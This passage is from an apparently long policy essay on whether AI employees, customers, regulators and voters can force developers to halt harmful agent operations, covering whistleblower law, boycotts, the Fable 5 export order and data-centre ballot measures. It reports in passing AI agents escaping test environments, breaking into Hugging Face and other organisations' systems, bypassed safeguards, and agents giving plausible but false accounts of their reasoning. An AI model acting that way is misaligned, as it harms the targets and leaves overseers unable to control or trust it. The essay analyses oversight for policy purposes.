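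Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports. He had more influence as a witness. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after his post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. In November, more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between AI's power and human control, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some insiders wanted training to stop. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Like the French reservists of 1957, the employees gave outsiders information that their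 superiors had not volunteered.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Its security team had been looking for the source of a news report about the design of its model Astra. The team asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

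All three deny leaking secrets, and so does Greenblatt. Balesni had been circulating a proposal that companies should not adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal. Korbak's job included working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She calls this a mistake and says she reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

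Outsiders can't settle this, since OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. A company may reasonably fire people who leak its designs, but the dismissals may discourage other staff whatever the reason, because they can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a similar warning from the researchers about the effect on OpenAI's culture. OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he also disputed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

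### What whistleblower law protects

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

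California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It forbids a frontier developer to punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, when they report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. A model evading its developer's control is one of them.
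- The company has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by misleading the public about its safety practices.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter. The board could then learn things the chief executive would prefer to withhold. If a fired employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

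SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most engineers. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Balesni discussed his proposal with an OpenAI director and a senior executive, and SB 53 might protect those conversations if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. It would not protect his messages to Greenblatt or a post like Coxon's.

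Other laws help in particular cases. California protects workers who refuse to take part in something illegal, but not those who refuse legal work that endangers the public. American law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and this protection has covered Anthropic's staff since November. An engineer at Anthropic may now be safer reporting a false statement to investors than reporting a dangerous agent. European Union law can protect people who go public about breaches of its AI Act if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

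Part of SB 53 may not last. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring safety plans or incident reports. Without those requirements, employees would have fewer breaches to report. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the provision on state law, and Wiblin urges its staff to keep objecting.

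### When agents can do the work

Wiblin thinks staff pressure works partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. But they may soon need much less of it, which would weaken that pressure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

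These figures need some care. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second one, and Claude still does that work under human supervision. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. How much a walkout would hurt depends on whether the agents' work needs checking, as an invented team of 100 engineers illustrates:

- If people do all the work and 50 of them leave, the team loses half its output.
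- If agents do 80 percent of the work and need no help, the same walkout costs only 10 percent.
- If people must check everything the agents produce and are already fully occupied, the team loses half its output again.

Anthropic is between the second and third cases and is probably moving towards the second. The company also needs to replace only the employees who refuse. In 2018 Google's managers had to postpone a security feature because nine engineers wouldn't build it. A manager with capable agents might need only one willing engineer to check the result. An agent may also decline a task, but its developer can change what it declines through training.

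With fewer staff, there would also be fewer witnesses. Agents don't resign and write to the newspapers, and the remaining employees may see only summaries of what thousands of agents have done.

Some people are still indispensable. Amodei wrote in November that today's models cannot build their successors without human involvement, though they may be able to in the near future. People still have to choose what to train, diagnose failed runs and control access to the models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A few people with that kind of access could do more to stop an operation than a petition with a thousand signatures, much as the Portuguese captains could do more than the emigrants.

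Thirty employees can talk to one another, and each knows that her refusal matters, so Olson's problem of the large group mostly disappears. But a small group is also cheaper to keep loyal. A company with $30 million to spend on retention could give 3,000 employees $10,000 each, or 30 employees $1 million each. The company also chooses who gets access, and it may prefer people who have never signed a protest letter.

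Whether a refusal has any effect also depends on the rules for using that access. One refusal stops a training run if all five people with access must approve it, but four refusals change nothing if any one of them can approve it alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples of the stricter rule. Before a rocket launch, every station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish her for it. AI workers would have the best chance of winning such a rule while their employers still need most of them.

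## Customers

A customer who objects to what a company does can stop paying the same day, without a vote or a lawyer, whereas a French taxpayer who objected to the Algerian war still had to pay for it. The threat to an operation depends on how much of the company's revenue the customer supplies, what she knows about the operation and how easily she can do without the product.

### Consumers

The best-measured boycott of an AI company is QuitGPT, which activists started in early 2026. They objected to $25 million of political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, some of it to a group supporting President Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks for "all lawful uses". The News International's *ChatGPT or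 ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026) reports that on 28 February, US users deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Downloads fell 13 percent that day and 5 percent the next, and Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States and six other countries.

Those percentages don't show how many people left. The campaign claimed 2.5 million, but that figure included people who had only pledged to stop or shared the news on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) uses a deliberately high guess of 10 million departures, about 1 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If one in twenty had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, which over a year is roughly 0.4 percent of the $30 billion it hoped to take in that year. A commenter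 in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt* wondered whether losing free users might even help OpenAI by reducing its computing costs.

By June, ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users, a mark it reached faster than any earlier app (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below half for the first time that month because more people were also choosing Google's Gemini (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). The activists had listed Gemini as an alternative, but Google can also promote it to everyone who uses its search engine or phones, so the boycott may have had little to do with the drop.

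The boycott coincided with a partial concession. Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Some of OpenAI's own staff were protesting too, so the concession can't be credited to customers alone. Consumers also can't check what happens on classified networks.

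Conditions also favoured this boycott. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter, who argued that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. The Pentagon deal was public, and users could easily switch to a rival app. Harm that agents do to strangers is usually harder to see and to trace to one product. In August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the research firm Sacra's profile of Anthropic (2026). Some people may have left over the attack, but not enough to reverse ChatGPT's growth.

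Consumers may also oppose a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers, but retired it the following February. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, then lost the benefit of that effort without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) divides their later demands into calls to restore access and claims of a right to refuse any switch the company imposed. If GPT-4o had been harming people outside the conversation, these users would have been in the same position as the settlers in Algeria.

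### Businesses that buy in bulk

Anthropic's revenue depends far more on a large business than on a small customer. According to Sacra's summary of the company's prospectus, about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they supplied 74 percent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average large customer therefore brought in about $2.2 million a year, and the average small one about $230. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic roughly as much revenue as losing 7 or 8 million small customers.

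Large customers have also promised little future spending. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or halt their spending. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Most customers pay by use, so they can cut their bills by sending Claude less work, without cancelling anything.

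The known reasons customers leave an AI supplier concern their own business. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Holmes, in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions*, suggests that some firms wanted the cheapest option. Anthropic's sales growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which thezvi attributes mainly to strong competition, unpopular versions of Claude and data-retention issues with its Fable model. That quarter, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Some customers may have left because of this, but thezvi does not list it as a cause.

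Switching costs help explain why harm to strangers has so little effect on customers' choice of AI supplier. Suppose a retailer would have to spend $4 million on testing, rewriting instructions and retraining staff to change its supplier (the figures are invented). If its current supplier's agents do $500 million of damage to other people, and the resulting bad publicity costs the retailer $1 million, it stays. If it already divided its work between two suppliers, moving the rest might cost only $200,000, and the same publicity would be enough to make it leave.

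Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. Their threat to leave is credible, although it only helps if the other supplier behaves better. Other companies may be unable to make that threat. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, in which 47 percent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. That figure is rough, because Zapier sells software for automating work and the executives were guessing about something most of them had never tried.

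Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google, which sell Claude on their cloud platforms and collect many of the payments. Reuters calculates that the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of those sales in 2025. They could in principle press Anthropic on behalf of thousands of buyers, but they would lose money by discouraging those sales.

### When the customer wants fewer limits

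In February 2026, newspapers reported that US forces had used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists reports of the feud that followed between Anthropic and the Defense Department. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the department demanded unrestricted access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. The label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic.

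Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of American citizens and on autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the department instead. In early March the department applied the label to Anthropic, "effective immediately", and Anthropic challenged it in court. OpenAI's Altman called the government's treatment of Anthropic a "very bad decision".

An ordinary customer can withdraw only its own spending. The department threatened to take away other customers' spending too, since many of the large companies that buy from Anthropic probably also sell to the government. It used this power to remove restraints.

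*Pathways to AGI* suggests that the rush of consumers to Claude shows that Anthropic's mission and market are better aligned than critics had assumed. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Subscriptions brought in only 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue had also grown twelvefold in 2025, before the dispute, so it would probably have kept growing anyway. The refusal kept Anthropic's own limits in place, but the military had another supplier before it applied the label.

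A government could use the same threat to demand tighter limits, outside inspection or proof that someone can switch the agents off. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. If he keeps that promise, Anthropic will keep its limits even when a defense secretary dislikes them. It would also concede little to a customer who wanted it to stop something.

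### Banks and hospitals that run their own agents

A bank that uses agents to assess loans is a customer of the agents' developer, but it also resembles a small home country, with a board that can halt the agents, a staff, and clients who can complain. If the agents treat borrowers unfairly, the bank may pay refunds and fines and lose clients. A hospital that uses agents to schedule operations is in a similar position, though its patients may be unable to go elsewhere.

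The bank's weakness is its limited knowledge of the AI system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the firm using a system best understands its purpose but may not know about faults that arose further up the supply chain. A developer may keep a fault quiet for commercial reasons or may not have noticed it. Some faults appear only when several companies' products work together. An agent's behaviour can also drift over time, and the agent may bring in others that the bank never chose. Regulators still hold the bank responsible for all of this.

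To retire its agents, a firm has to know which ones are running, who is in charge of each, which accounts they can use and who will take over the work. It is easy to lose track of this. A purchasing manager might set an agent to reorder stock every night and then change jobs, leaving nobody who remembers it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about agents that carry on with an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They want a named person to answer for every standing instruction, and they call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

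There is little evidence on how many firms could find and stop all their agents. In Zapier's poll, which measures the related problem of dependence, 27 percent of respondents said that their firms relied on AI vendors for nearly all of their operations. A better, unplanned test came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed", while everyone else scrambled. He is only one executive, and he has software to sell, but he was describing something that had happened. Even so, a forced shutdown shows only whether a firm can work without a model, not whether it could have found and stopped every agent itself.

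Stopping the agents gets harder as staff leave. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and has kept 150 people who can each settle ten a day (these figures are also invented). If it halts its agents, 8,500 claims a day go unanswered, and after ten working days 85,000 people are waiting for money. A manager who sees the agents refusing one valid claim in fifty might reasonably leave them running while she looks for the fault. Keeping more claims handlers than the insurer needs on a normal day would make a halt possible, but it would reduce the savings that led the insurer to buy agents.

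A developer that cuts off a customer's access loses money too. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### How the customers compare

| Customer | Bears the cost? | Has the information? | Can order a retreat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Seldom, when the harm falls on others | Mostly after press coverage | Not directly, but a public outcry may win a change of terms |
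| Large business buyers | When the harm reaches their own business | About their own use, but little about the developer's internal work | The largest have real influence if they have another supplier |
| Governments as buyers | Mainly through politics | About their own use | They can press hard, for more restraint or less |
| Firms running their own agents | Yes, though not for all the harm | Partly | Yes, if they can find the agents and do the work without them |

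Firms that run their own agents come closest to passing all three tests, but only for those agents. A hospital can halt its scheduling agents, but it has no say over what the same model does elsewhere, including inside the company that built it.

The largest buyers could have more influence over developers than they do now. Because there are so few long-term contracts, they could make prompt notice of serious incidents a condition of buying, and so learn of them before they are in the news. But they have little reason to ask about harm to strangers if it doesn't affect them.

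## Regulators and governments

A regulator can fine a company or order its product off the market, and the company has to obey even if its directors, investors and customers all disagree. But officials hold that power on behalf of other people. Legislators write the law, ministers choose who enforces it, and both depend on voters. So a regulator is better understood as a constituency's instrument than as a constituency itself, because its staff may be able to order a retreat but suffer little of the harm that would justify one. If voters lose interest, the regulator keeps its powers but hears mostly from people who work for the companies it regulates.

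A government as a whole is harder to classify. It taxes the companies, buys their services and may run agents of its own, so it can benefit from an operation as well as be held responsible for it.

### What an official stands to lose

An official who lets a harmful operation continue still gets paid, and she can lose her reputation or her post only if somebody blames her. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Officials who answer to those politicians have similar reasons to avoid blame.

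Critics have long argued that the US Food and Drug Administration is too cautious because the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and have lawyers, while patients who die waiting for a good drug don't know that it would have saved them. With an AI-run operation that has already started, the same pressure probably favors letting it continue. A halt immediately hurts the company and every customer whose work stops, while the people it protects may never find out that they were in danger.

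Suppose an official believes there is a 5 percent chance that a company's agents will cause a $100 billion disaster, and that halting them would cost $1 billion. A halt would benefit the public, since the expected loss from carrying on is $5 billion. But she thinks a halt carries a 10 percent risk of ending her career, because she could never prove that the disaster would have happened. If she waits, she loses her job only if the disaster happens and she is blamed for it. If the chance of being blamed is 40 percent, her risk from waiting is 2 percent, so she waits. She would make the same choice if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, because her own risks would be the same.

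Once a credible source has warned the official in writing, she would almost certainly be blamed if harm followed, and she might raise her estimate of the danger to 15 percent. Waiting is then riskier for her than acting, so she orders the halt. She might do the same if the warning were exaggerated, because with it on file, halting needlessly may be safer for her than delaying for good reasons.

### What the companies tell them

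In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the European Commission lacked an overall picture of that year's escapes by AI agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed the incident reports that European law requires, but the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

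The Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November, almost four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe.

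Better paperwork would solve only part of this problem. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a firm can predict the risks of its own activity and explain what went wrong. But an AI agent can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. They conclude that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. A company that relies on the agent's account could honestly pass on a false explanation.

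The AI Office does have ways to get information without relying on the operator. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These could help it pass the information test, but it is too early to know how much they bring in. Before August the Commission could only ask for access, so each developer decided what its future regulator could examine. IAPP reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to let European institutions use Claude Mythos.

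### What they can order

| Power | What it allows or requires | Main limit | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Requests for information, model evaluations, corrective measures, market restrictions, fines | Reaches the EU market; doubtful for models still in testing | Requests for information; no known restriction or fine |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | No power to withdraw a model | No widely reported fine |
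| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosures | Starts in January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois law | Audits | Audits start in 2028 | Not yet |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary | Contains no penalty to use |
| US export controls | A licence before foreign nationals may use a model | Written for exports; reach over remote use disputed | Yes, for 18 days in June |

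The EU's powers are the strongest of those written with AI in mind. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. At Anthropic's October sales rate, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, or eleven days' sales. A developer could treat that as a cost of doing business, but losing the European market would be much harder to absorb.

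Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents of 2026, which happened during evaluations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Even on the official's reading, the Commission could act only after the agents had escaped and could not stop the tests in advance.

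California's law reaches further inside the company in one respect, because it requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could therefore learn about an operation that never leaves the company. But the state can only ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At October's rate, Anthropic earned that much in about six and a half minutes. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Illinois's audits may make such reports easier to trust.

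President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks these promises risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no court can enforce them. The argument for starting with voluntary rules is that they sometimes become law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later. But that possibility doesn't help anyone who needs to stop an operation before such a law exists.

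### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for every customer, but left its other models running.

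Commerce cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Just Security notes that the government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis. The public first read the letter when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June.

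Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was:

- **The government's side:** David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and they imposed the controls after it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out this account alongside the company's.
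- **Anthropic's side:** The company said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated attack.

Anthropic's tests are more persuasive than Sacks's general description because they are specific enough for others to repeat, though the company was defending its own product.

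Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

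By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for its research.

As a demonstration of recall, the order was faster than any by a board or customer that year, but it was narrower than it looked. Commerce restricted foreign nationals, and apparently nothing in its letter prevented Anthropic's American staff from using the models inside the company. A developer's internal operation could therefore have continued with fewer people supervising it.

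The information came from outside Anthropic, which is rare, although the source, Amazon, is Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller. Government testers had helped Anthropic examine Fable's safeguards before the release, and no one had found a way to defeat them broadly. Another part of the government ordered the model's withdrawal three days after launch. Anthropic reports that Commerce's own AI testing centre later called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described the centre's view fairly, the original order looks hasty.

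Officials may have had other motives. The Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Bove suggests that the risk of another shutdown gave it another reason to cooperate. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite, and it may also have had a real security worry. But without a published reason for the order, voters could not judge whether officials had used the power on their behalf.

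The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. A user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself, so this is hard to call an export. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members doubted existing law was enough. A software company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never have to decide.

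### Binding every competitor at once

Developers such as Anthropic say they would fall behind if they stopped alone. A law can apply to every developer on the same day, so no company falls behind by obeying it, and a cautious company no longer has to trust its rivals to be cautious.

Anthropic's leaders accept this argument. Days before the Fable order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, and he asked for protection against political favouritism. In its protest of 12 June, the company repeated its support for such a power, provided officials followed a transparent process set out in law. That position is convenient for a company under an order it dislikes, but it is consistent with what Amodei wrote before the order.

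In June the government restricted Fable but, Rozenshtein reports, had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The capability stayed on the market, since customers who lost Fable could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. According to DW, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. This extended the restraints to a second developer, but officials published no rule that other developers could consult.

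A state's orders also have much less force outside its borders. The Commission can set terms for any company that sells in Europe, and Washington can regulate any company that operates in the United States, but neither can stop a Chinese developer from training a model at home. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, is Chinese. Rival states have sometimes managed to inspect each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the American and Soviet inspectors who visited one another's missile sites after 1987. Verifying that a rival has stopped a training run would probably be harder than counting missiles.

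### When the state wants the operation to continue

The argument for relying on state power assumes that the state wants the operation to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments depend on the AI companies they regulate for their own operations, and sometimes for investments and taxes. In June, federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos 5. The settlement also gave the government computing power, early access and help from Anthropic's staff. If the government halted Anthropic's work for long, it would lose these too.

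Governments that believe they are in an AI race are more reluctant to order a halt. Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Rozenshtein saw a milder form of this concern in the Fable dispute, where officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A government that measures its strength by its companies' progress will see a halt as a national loss, even if the agents are harming its own citizens.

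The conflict is sharpest when the state runs the agents itself. France was the operator in Algeria, and successive governments fought on for years after their own officials reported torture. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office could not restrain a European army's agents even if it learned what they were doing.

Dependence can also make a government more demanding. A ministry that relies on a model suffers directly when the model fails, so its officials have a stake that an ordinary regulator lacks, and it can insist on inspection before it buys. But the ministry will usually want a repair. In June the government got a stricter filter, and the models were back in less than three weeks. That is reasonable when a filter can fix the fault. If the operation as a whole caused the harm, the ministry could end the harm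 only by giving up something it needed.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, the European Commission has less at stake in their success than the US government does, and may be readier to act against them. But Europeans also use the models and want them for defending their own networks. Even if the Commission removed a model from the European market, the developer could keep running its own agents in California.

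## Voters in the deploying state, and people outside it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google direct their agents from the United States, so American voters are in roughly the position French voters held during the Algerian war. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, they elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many governors. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remained president. People in about ten states also voted on local proposals to restrict data centres, where AI models run.

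Americans had more reason to think about what AI agents do than in any previous election, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than four months earlier. But most of the AI questions voters got to answer were about buildings rather than agents.

### What voters told the pollsters

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) draws on interviews with thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before it. American news organisations usually share the cost of such a poll. For the 2025 elections, according to CBS News, the research company SSRS ran one for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC that included registered voters reached online and by telephone. If the six shared a poll again in 2026, their figures come from one survey and do not confirm each other.

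NBC's exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. CBS News reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most voters see AI doing more harm than good.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation, collected several other questions that gave a very different impression.

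| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, national | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| Exit polls in Texas, Ohio and Mississippi | The same | 57%, 55% and 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI and data centres the most important issue | Under 1% |
| Gallup | Rank of AI and data centres among 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |

These results can all be right, because a voter can call half a dozen issues crucial but name only one as the most important. In several of NBC's exit polls, AI came last among the issues listed, behind the cost of living and corruption. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the answers don't distinguish voters worried about AI agents breaking into websites from those worried about a data centre near their homes.

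### One question at a time

A local ballot measure avoids part of this problem because voters decide a single issue. With such a vote, the 60 million residents in the invented example could have ended the operation that was overcharging them. The data-centre measures are the closest real case.

Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a later count of 44 restrictions approved. In both counts, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings before the town approves large industrial projects.

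Most of the other results were not close. Restrictions won 87 percent of the vote in Perry, 80 percent in Trenton and 79 percent in Sunbury, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Sunbury and Trenton banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Urbana, Hubbard and several other towns banned all data centres. In Kansas, one measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

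Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier, including the mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot*. Councillors elsewhere will probably remember that when a developer next asks for a permit.

But these votes came late for many projects. Ohio has more than 200 planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those that already have permits or are being built to go ahead largely as planned. Conserve Ohio, the campaign behind many of the measures, is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would ban large data centres statewide. It hopes to put the amendment to voters in 2027.

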